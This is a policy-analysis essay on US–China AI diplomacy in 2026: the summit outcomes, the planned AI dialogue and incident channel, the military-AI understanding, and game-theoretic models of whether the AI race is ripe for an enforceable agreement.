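Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of outcomes. The Chinese list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The South Korean news agency Yonhap quoted the fact sheet's paragraph on AI in a report that The Korea Times published as *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

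| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
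| Shared vocabulary | Both sides will use "super intelligence" | No mention |

The dialogue is a level 1 measure and the channel a level 2 one. On both, the two texts agree closely.

The disagreement over vocabulary is odd but not very important. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than any human. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, because he says "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. A reader who saw only the American text might conclude that the two governments had set up talks about machines escaping human control. The Chinese text doesn't support that conclusion, and the term that China had supposedly agreed to adopt doesn't appear in it.

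Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, gave reporters a fuller account, published in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and had observed that their countries should draw on their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". Neither point is in China's own list of eight. The remark about guarding against each other is presumably aimed at the chip controls, and an American official seems very unlikely to include it in a fact sheet.

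Two days later, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva, so the new dialogue had not changed its view of where global rules should come from.

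Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report mainly covers a speech Bessent gave in New York on 10 November, in which he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

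Level 3 concerns testing, but Bessent's plan would not reach that level. Two governments can compare their testing methods for years without agreeing on a common one.

### Shenzhen and the understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said on American television the next day that the two had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. His account, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is almost the only source for what the meeting produced on AI.

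Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later in the interview he referred to launching a "major military operation". The first version would require human involvement even when a single drone chooses a target, while the others would let the drone choose alone if a human had ordered the operation as a whole. Armed forces are far more likely to use AI for small, fast decisions than for starting wars, so most of the practical effect depends on which version the presidents had in mind.

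The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but does not confirm it. In Xinhua's report of the meeting, reposted as China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to make sure that it always remains under human control. The report does not mention military decisions and attributes no remark about AI to Trump. Xi urged a general principle on both countries, whereas Bessent described a specific agreement.

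A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had yet explained how the arrangement would work.

In Lima in 2024, the presidents affirmed human control only over the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments published the same sentence saying so. The Shenzhen understanding goes further but is much less well documented. If it counts as an agreement at all, it is a level 2 one.

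At the same summit, Trump ruled out anything more ambitious. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. Trump's position is compatible with the military understanding, because a promise about military command does not restrict what American companies may build.

### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

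As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to a Beijing Daily item that 华尔街见闻 ran as *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (roughly, "When will the first meeting of the China–US AI dialogue take place?"). Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry does not run the dialogue, which would fit with the dialogue's origin in the trade talks.

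The governments may regard the promise as kept anyway. Yonhap wrote in September that "the next exchange" probably meant the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said before that meeting that it would advance the dialogue. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) instead described an AI-specific dialogue scheduled for November. Officials could also have met without announcing it. But if the presidents' meeting was the whole exchange, the dialogue has hardly started, because a few minutes between two presidents with Taiwan and tariffs on the agenda is a poor substitute for a session on how to test models.

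On 10 November, Bessent still described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and there appears to be no later announcement that it is operating. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. By mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

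The prepared text of Bessent's speech suggested that each nation would alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to a paraphrase in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The system would therefore depend on each government telling its main rival about its own failures, possibly before telling its own public.

Some Americans have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow signed the memorandum for their hotline on 20 June 1963, and the line was working by 30 August, about ten weeks later. By early December 2026, about ten weeks had also passed since the Washington summit. The comparison is a little unfair, because a hotline between two heads of government does not need a definition of an incident. But the 1963 memorandum had an annex specifying the telegraph circuits and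 the equipment at each end, while the Washington texts of 2026 contain only one sentence about the channel.

### Why 2024 stalled and 2026 produced something

The easiest explanation is trade. In Geneva, the Chinese side complained about chip controls to officials who had no mandate to relax them. By 2026 the two countries had a trade truce, which the presidents extended by two months in Washington, and the same negotiators handled both AI and the trade complaints. According to Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump*, Trump had also weakened policies meant to slow China's technological progress and had allowed American companies to sell China more advanced chips.

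The trade explanation accounts for the venue better than for the outcome. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American commerce department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent nevertheless reported an understanding on military AI after the meeting. Perhaps AI talks depend less on chips than they did in 2024, or perhaps Beijing had not yet had time to respond. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where the truce seems likely to come up. If the truce collapsed and the AI dialogue continued, that would cast serious doubt on the trade explanation.

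A second explanation is that leaders who hold a summit want something to announce. The nuclear understanding, the dialogue, the incident channel and the military understanding all came out of meetings between presidents, while the officials who met in Geneva without their leaders produced nothing. Trump and Xi had also planned four meetings for 2026, which would call for several announcements. The Associated Press judged that the Washington summit had brought no major breakthroughs, and an AI dialogue is useful to leaders in that position because it sounds important and commits neither side to much. In the same report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing-based think tank, was more positive. He thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management was an effort to make stability more durable.

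But a wish for results can't explain why AI was on the list in 2026, because summits can produce many kinds of results. The Washington summit also yielded a Chinese plan to import American coal. Alarm about new AI capabilities might explain it. Singer observed that Chinese institutions had begun testing for extreme risks by then, and Martin described how the dangers had become much more prominent in American debate. Two worried governments might also be expected to start by setting up an incident channel.

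The officials did not sound very alarmed, or at least not about the same thing. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Bessent, describing the Shenzhen meeting, warned of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. His alarm was as much about China as about AI, and his remedy was an argument for racing. If fear of AI was the main reason the two governments set up a telephone line, it was still too weak to make Trump consider a limit.

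The remaining explanation is that what the two sides agreed requires little of them. Nobody has to stop training a model, open a data centre to inspectors or give up a weapon. This is the best explanation for why the results stop at level 2, but it does not explain the timing. A dialogue would have required just as little in 2024, when the Geneva talks lapsed after one meeting, and in 2025, when there were no comparable talks.

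Because the agreements require little of either government, there is also a limit to what anyone can infer from them. In the hypothetical scores at the start, both states preferred an incident channel to no deal before anything had frightened them. If the real governments were in that position in 2024, they needed only an occasion to sign in 2026 and could do so without changing their minds about the race. The truce and the summits provided that occasion, which seems the most likely explanation for the timing. Alarm probably helped put AI on the agenda, but the evidence for that is weaker because neither government has explained why it agreed when it did.

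### Talks for delay or for show

A more cynical view is that one or both governments are talking to gain time or to look responsible. Zartman allows for this by restricting ripeness theory to serious negotiations.

Delay is the less convincing of the two motives. Talks that don't slow development give neither country more time in the race, because both keep building while their officials meet. The talks could still delay other things. China might hope that an active dialogue would discourage Washington from tightening the chip controls, but if so, the November restrictions suggest that it didn't work. The American administration might hope to quiet domestic calls for a treaty, such as Senator Sanders's, by pointing out that it is already talking to Beijing.

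Image is a more plausible motive for the talks. The Chinese government has long wanted Washington to treat it as an equal, and both governments' summit texts describe a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". A bilateral dialogue on a technology as important as AI supports China's claim to equal status, whatever the officials discuss. Asked about global governance, Guo began by saying that China plays a constructive and responsible part in it. On the American side, Bessent listed the military understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia before anyone had published the understanding's terms.

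Still, such a motive doesn't make an agreement worthless. A channel that two governments set up for appearances would carry a real warning as well as any other, provided somebody was on duty at both ends. Observers can watch for steps that take some effort and bring little publicity, such as naming the offices that will send and receive alerts, defining a serious incident, running a test message, or sending people who evaluate models to the next session. If the Miami meeting produces only another sentence welcoming the dialogue, the cynical view will look stronger.

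## Is the AI race a mutually hurting stalemate?

On the evidence of late 2026, the AI race is not yet a mutually hurting stalemate. For Zartman, the decisive factor is whether each side believes it is stuck, and neither government appears to believe this. Test scores and chip counts matter mainly as reasons a leader might come to believe it.

Victory is harder to define in AI than in a war. It might mean staying a few months ahead of the rival year after year, or building a lead so large that the rival could no longer resist economically or militarily, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. A government that wants only to stay a few months ahead can feel it is winning for as long as it does so, and the race could continue indefinitely.

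### Can either side still win?

The United States is ahead. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one score, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four months to 14. In the spring of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, was eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In September, the New York Times report *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) gave the usual Western estimate as about six months.

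That summer the lead had looked much less secure. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat new models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one type of programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Other reports expressed the gap as a percentage:

- 2.7% in April, from Stanford University's AI Index, in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026);
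- 6% in June, a "record low" from Bloomberg Intelligence, in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026);
- about 3% in October, also the lowest on record, in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

These figures can't all be on the same scale, because 6% in June would not be a record low after 2.7% in April. Percentages are also a poor measure of time, because the last few points near the top of a test can take months to gain.

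The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares closed models with open ones, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Most leading Chinese models have been open. The open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are secret, presumably because developers find it easier to do well on questions they have seen.

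Governments care most about the abilities that could hurt them, and Kimi K3 was well behind on those. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running its own code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

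Chinese developers have stayed close to their American rivals partly through distillation, which here means training their own models on the answers of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the methods were becoming more sophisticated, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation helps developers keep up, but it is a poor way to overtake because it requires a more capable model to copy.

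American companies have begun to block it. The Chinese developer Z.AI missed a November release date for its next flagship model partly for this reason, according to Reuters' sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. If that happens, the gap will probably widen in 2027.

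### Chips and minerals

Export controls on chips are Washington's main way of widening its narrow lead, but it has applied them inconsistently. In January 2026 the commerce department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, and began to judge each application separately (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In May it reminded exporters that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever they are located (BIS, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

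The November rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad requires export licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil (Reuters, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must also identify their end users (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, 2026).

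So the rule could hurt China a lot if Washington enforces it. But even if China lost both sources entirely, it would still have about 60% of the forecast total. The United States also can't win by crippling one company, because China has dozens of capable developers (Gul 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). The controls can plausibly preserve a lead of months, but it is much less clear that they could produce a decisive one.

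China can also hurt the United States. It makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment, and about 80% of its natural graphite. The Straits Times credits Chinese export controls on such minerals with helping make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. In June 2026 China put export controls on ten American firms, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials, in response to a Pentagon blacklist (Kok (2026), in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*). After the November chip rule, however, it extended its pause on restricting gallium and some other minerals.

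The trade war over chips and minerals fits Zartman's definition much better than the AI race does. Both sides escalated in 2025, both were hurting, and neither could make the other give in, so they agreed to a truce. But the truce has relieved the pain, and the remaining standoff is close to the soft, stable stalemate that parties can live with for years. According to Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai, China is deliberately keeping the AI dispute from spilling over into the truce. This is sensible crisis management, but it also means that mineral shortages don't pressure anyone to negotiate about AI.

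### When AI does the research

AI systems already help build their successors. If they come to do most of the work, a lead of a few months could become much more valuable.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when AI doubles the speed of its research. The follower gets the same boost when it reaches the same level, six months later. By then the leader has done work that would have taken 12 months at the old pace, while the follower has done six months' worth, so the gap has doubled to 12 months' worth of progress. After that it stops growing. If the follower never gets the boost, perhaps because it lacks chips, the gap reaches 18 months' worth a year after the leader's boost and continues to widen.

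Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Research might speed up by far more than a factor of two, or scarce chips might hold back the leader as well. The uncertainty matters more for ripeness than the answer does, because neither government has to conclude that it is stuck as long as a breakthrough seems possible. The one in front can hope for a decisive lead, and the one behind can hope that the next method will be cheaper to copy.

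Zartman describes a less static version of the stalemate that seems to fit AI better, in which the stronger side's advantage shrinks as the weaker side gains, and both find the change painful. In the summer of 2026 the American advantage did seem to be shrinking. But a government that expects to catch up has a reason to wait, and one that sees its lead shrinking may decide to speed up its AI development.

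### Would sabotage stop a winner?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a kind of stalemate already exists. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They claim that if one state alone built superintelligence, it would threaten every other state, because it might use the system to dominate them or might lose control of it. Its rivals therefore could not let it finish the project.

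Rivals would also have ways to stop it. They could spy on the project, sabotage its training runs through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, which are large and hard to hide. A government that knows this will not expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so it won't try. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep this deterrent stable, they want governments to say in advance how they would respond and to build data centres away from cities.

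If they are right, neither side can escalate to victory, which is half of a hurting stalemate. But Peter Wildeford (2025) doubts that the threat would work. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, he argues that a rival may not see how close a project is to success, that no clear line marks when to strike, and that an attack may only delay the project. Nuclear deterrence has fewer of these problems, because a missile launch is unmistakable and its consequences are certain.

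In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND (2025) object to the nuclear comparison because under mutual assured destruction a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under the AI version it threatens to strike first at a country that has only been building computers, which is closer to preventive war. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that fear of a decisive lead could prompt attacks on data centres, or Chinese action against Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. It adds that either government might act on a mistaken belief that the other was ahead.

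Sabotage doesn't have to be certain to deter, since a government about to spend hundreds of billions of dollars might be put off by a moderate chance of losing it all. But a leader has to notice the threat to be deterred by it, and neither the US nor China has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's training runs or visibly slowed down out of fear of sabotage. They may have exchanged such warnings in private. On the public evidence, mutual sabotage is a theory about how leaders ought to reason and does not yet describe what Trump or Xi believes.

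### Does the race hurt yet?

The AI race is hurting some people. The Cairo Review essay, which opposes the chip controls, puts the cost of the disruption to the semiconductor industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. Chinese developers are missing release dates. The two governments have also begun to shut out each other's models. According to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), Chinese authorities told users to remove Anthropic's models. In October, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI.

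MacCarthy argues that a wider American ban would be expensive. Airbnb reportedly uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service, and Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But the costs fall on companies and their customers, so a president can tolerate them for a long time.

These costs also come from particular policies. Washington could ease most of China's complaints by relaxing its controls, and Beijing could ease most American worries about minerals by making its pause permanent. Both countries could then race as fast as before, perhaps faster.

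Domestic trouble over AI in the United States has the same limitation. Large data centres in small towns became an election issue in 2026 (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026)), but Congress or a state could deal with that without an agreement with China.

Unlike a deadlocked trench war, the AI race brings governments a great deal that they want. Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, and Trump regularly talks about the jobs and taxes that data centres bring.

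The damage that would justify a strict agreement lies mostly in the future. South Africa's leaders were already hurting when they negotiated to avert a catastrophe, but a government in the AI race would have to act almost entirely on a forecast that experts dispute.

### What the leaders say

Trump's public statements don't suggest that he thinks the United States is stuck. In July 2026 he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" and that America was "substantially number one", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). In August he said the country was "way ahead", though he also said he never wanted to underestimate China (IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026)). In September he blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things that "won't happen".

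The summits did not change Trump's tone. On 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said that whoever won the AI race would win everything, according to the Egyptian newspaper El Watan (2026). On 4 December he again claimed superiority over China and said that whoever got ahead first would win, according to the Russian site Life.ru (2026).

The president would have reasons to claim a lead even if he privately feared a deadlock, especially with another meeting with Xi due within two weeks. But his administration has also acted as if it could win, by tightening the chip rules and refusing to slow its own companies.

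The Chinese government's view is harder to judge, partly because its officials tend to avoid calling AI a race. On 20 October the commerce ministry said that American measures severely harmed Chinese companies, and urged Washington to make good use of the new AI dialogue (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). The statement is only weak evidence of ripeness, even though it combines a complaint of harm with a call for talks. The ministry blamed American policy for the harm, asked for the restrictions to be lifted, and described Chinese AI companies as developing rapidly. It did not suggest that competing with the United States was futile.

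Chinese officials also sound willing to wait. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told reporters in November that Beijing was "having some patience" with Washington and still had many options. State media present China as catching up. Xi's calls for AI to remain under human control show some concern about the danger, but they don't show that he thinks China cannot win.

Volz and Metz report that both sides see the race as decisive for military, technological and economic power. In *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?*, Sheng (2025) compares the rivalry to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side fears missing a strategic window. Neither leader has said anything like Peter Brooke's admission in 1989 that the IRA could not be defeated militarily.

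### Why the leader's beliefs decide

An invented example shows how much depends on these beliefs. Let winning the race be worth 100 to a government, losing it −50, a catastrophe −500, and a deal 30. The government believes it has a chance p of winning if no catastrophe occurs, and that racing brings a chance d of catastrophe. Racing is then worth

(1 − d) × (100p − 50(1 − p)) − 500d.

Suppose a government thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, racing is worth 43.9, which is more than the deal, so it races. At 5%, racing is worth only 27.25, so it prefers the deal. Its preference switches at about 4.5%.

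A government that thinks its chance of winning is only 30% would welcome the deal, because racing is worth −14.9 to it even with the risk of catastrophe at 2%.

The more confident a government is, the more danger it will accept:

| Believed chance of winning | Value of racing with no catastrophe | Deal becomes better when the believed risk of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0% (always better) |
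| 60% | 40 | 1.9% |
| 70% | 55 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 85 | 9.4% |

This table doesn't include the true probabilities because a government that is wrong about its chances will choose just as firmly as one that is right.

Suppose both governments believe they have a 70% chance of winning and that the risk of catastrophe is 2%. They can't both be right, since the two chances add up to 140%, but both race. If their chances are really even, racing is worth 14.5 to each of them, and each has turned down a deal worth 30. Reports that the gap is shrinking may not correct the mistake, because the side that is behind can read them as proof that it is about to overtake, and the side that is ahead can read them as a reason to press its advantage while it lasts.

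Accurate beliefs would not always help either. If both sides agreed that the leader had a 70% chance of winning and the follower 30%, the follower would want the deal and the leader would refuse. With a 2% risk of catastrophe, both want the deal only if they think the leader's chance is below about 61%. This part of the example most resembles a stalemate, and it requires both sides to recognise that they are almost evenly matched.

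Both governments would also prefer the deal if they raised their estimates of the risk of catastrophe to 5%, even though each still thought it was ahead. A frightening incident might raise their estimates that much. Trump's statements suggest that he sees a high chance of winning and a low chance of catastrophe, which is about the worst combination for an agreement.

The example also suggests that the pressure in the real race is badly targeted. At 70% and 2%, racing beats the deal by 13.9 points, so the leader would choose the deal if something reduced the value of racing by more than that. But American export controls hurt China, which is behind and needs less persuading. Chinese mineral controls do hurt the leader, but Beijing has used them to win relief on tariffs and chips, and has not asked for limits on AI in return.

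These results depend on the invented values. If a catastrophe counted as −2,000, the government with a 70% chance of winning would switch at a risk of about 1.2%, so two officials who agreed on every probability could still disagree about what to do. The value of the deal is just as debatable. If fear of cheating instead reduced that value from 30 to 20, the same government would keep racing until the risk reached 6.3%.

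### Nuclear parity and the agreements of 1972

The Cold War is a test of these ideas in an arms race whose main contestants never fought each other directly. On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. One, an interim agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

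The timing of the US-Soviet arms talks fits a stalemate. In 1966 the United States had about three times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union. When President Lyndon Johnson proposed limits on missile defences in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, refused. By late 1969 the two countries had nearly equal numbers of intercontinental missiles, and the talks opened in Helsinki that November.

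By then neither side could expect to survive a nuclear war by building more. An attacker could overwhelm new defences by adding warheads, probably for less money. The Americans were also paying heavily for the war in Vietnam, and the Soviets for their forces along the Chinese border. Henry Kissinger negotiated much of SALT I through a private channel. In 1974, while mediating in the Middle East, he wrote that "stalemate is the most propitious condition for settlement", a remark Zartman quotes.

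The United States was still well ahead in missiles when Johnson offered talks, so parity cannot have been what convinced Washington to seek them. Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, had already concluded that having more missiles was of little use against an opponent that could destroy American cities anyway. This supports Zartman's emphasis on perception but weakens the claim that parity produced the agreements.

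Politics also affected the dates. The two governments were about to announce talks in August 1968 when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the Americans postponed them. Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 gave Moscow a new reason to improve relations with Washington. Parity lasted long after 1972 without reliably producing more agreements. The two countries signed SALT II in 1979, but the US Senate never approved it.

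The interim agreement is also weak evidence that either side felt stuck. It limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the race was already shifting to warheads. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. The ABM Treaty is better evidence, because both sides gave up nationwide missile defence, which they might otherwise have built at great expense. Parity probably helped most where both governments had come to believe that further effort would achieve nothing.

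Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to believe that about more capable AI, which keeps providing money and military uses whether or not the rival has it too. Kosygin's refusal also shows a weakness in the numerical example, which gave both sides 30 points for a deal. A freeze can leave the side that is behind permanently inferior. A deal that locked in America's advantage in chips might be worth much less than 30 to China, and Beijing could reject it even if it believed it was losing.

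## Can each side believe that the other would keep a deal?

A government that feels stuck will still avoid serious talks if it sees no way out. The general hope of a way out that Zartman requires may be enough for a government to promise to meet or to send warnings. But before it agrees to stop training stronger models, it will want to believe that the other side would comply, and that the people it is negotiating with can make their own companies and agencies comply.

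### When keeping a deal pays

If two governments played the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier only once, each would do better by cheating. But governments expect to deal with each other for years, so one that cheats today may lose the benefits of the deal later.

With the scores used there, a government gets 3 in every period while both comply. If it cheats, it gets 4 until the other side finds out. The deal then collapses, and both get 2 in every period from then on. Let w be the weight the government puts on the next period compared with this one, so that with w = 0.9 a point next period is worth 0.9 points now. Complying for good is worth 3/(1 − w). Cheating that the other side discovers after one period is worth 4 + 2w/(1 − w). Complying is at least as good when

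3 ≥ 4(1 − w) + 2w,

which means that w must be at least 0.5.

Now suppose the cheating goes unseen for four periods. The cheater collects 4 points four times before the deal collapses, and the condition becomes

3 ≥ 4(1 − w⁴) + 2w⁴.

This requires w to be at least about 0.84. A government with w = 0.7 would therefore keep a deal if its rival could catch it cheating after one period, but break the same deal if its rival needed four. Its goals are the same in both cases, so whether it keeps the deal has little to do with trustworthiness in the ordinary sense.

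### What a decisive win would change

The threat of collapse deters a cheater only if the other side can still respond. If four periods of secret work gave the cheater a decisive strategic advantage worth 10 points in every later period, whatever its rival did, cheating would be the better choice at every value of w. A more patient government would have a stronger incentive to cheat, because it puts more weight on the years after its victory.

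A real attempt to win the race by cheating might fail. If it succeeds with probability q, and otherwise the deal collapses after four periods as before, a government with w = 0.9 complies only if q is below about 6%. Even a government that valued the future as much as the present would cheat if q were above 12.5%. On these invented numbers, the deal could survive if inspectors missed many small violations, but only if they missed very few that might win the race.

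*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) argues that groups in a civil war face a similar danger when they disarm, which is why they usually need an outside guarantor. By contrast, states that sign an ordinary arms treaty keep enough of their forces to survive a betrayal. Whether an AI agreement resembles a civil war settlement or an arms treaty depends on how fast a cheater could pull ahead. People who expect AI to improve itself very quickly tend to want a deal most, but also have the most reason to fear that someone would break it.

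A pause may also become less safe as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. At first the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch the leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so by month 24 the follower would need only 5.7 months. As this time shrinks, the leader has less time to respond, and deterring a breakout takes more monitoring. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the deal to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out a deal from the start.

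The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, much longer than any of these results. But the model's deadline comes largely from the growth in chips, so a pause that also restricted chip production would presumably last longer.

Gan also finds that if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This complicates ripeness theory. Near-equality makes both sides more likely to feel stuck, but in this model it also makes their agreement harder to enforce.

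### Why a long future can delay agreement

The repeated game begins after the two governments have settled on terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, adds the bargaining that comes first. His condition for an enforceable deal can be written as

rD ≤ ln[(cheat − collapse) / (cheat − comply)],

where r is the rate at which a government discounts the future and D is the time before the other side can detect cheating and respond. With scores of 4, 3 and 2, the right-hand side is ln 2, which gives the same thresholds of 0.5 and 0.84. The condition has to hold for both states. A state with poor terms gets less from complying and is more tempted to cheat, so lopsided deals are harder to enforce between equally powerful states. A freeze that left China permanently behind would have this problem even if Beijing signed it.

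In the bargaining stage of Fearon's model, two states would each accept either of two deals over no deal, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out, hoping the other will give in. The longer they expect the agreement to last, the more the better terms are worth to them and the longer they are willing to wait. So a long future makes a deal harder to reach, although it also makes the deal easier to enforce.

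In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest of the model's solutions, they agree within a year about 63% of the time. If they discounted the future by only 5% a year, the average wait under the same formula would rise from one year to two, and they would agree within a year only about 39% of the time.

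The result depends on there being only two possible deals. Fearon admits that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when states can offer any compromise. Still, the result supports a fixed-term agreement, like the one Finke suggests, over a permanent one, because governments have less reason to fight over terms that will expire. However, they also have less to lose by cheating near the end.

Fearon also explains why enforcement can look unimportant to someone who studies only real negotiations. Governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable don't bargain seriously over it. They discuss how monitoring might work, sign something vague for political reasons, or don't meet at all. The American–Chinese record since 2024, including the incident channel, mostly fits the pattern of vague agreements. The two governments have not quarrelled over the terms of a training cap, probably because neither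 expects to sign one.

### Inspections can reveal too much

States seldom agree to arms control built on inspections, even though with enough inspectors a government could spot cheating at once and would not need to trust anyone. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) study this with a model in which one state could arm in secret and the other wants to check that it doesn't. The inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

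If it takes inspections at forty sites to deter a state from cheating, but the state can safely open only twenty, no number of inspections will work. In the model, if openness carried no military risk, some level of monitoring short of perfect would always be enough to support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because its leaders believed that the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003 to end programmes that were no longer running.

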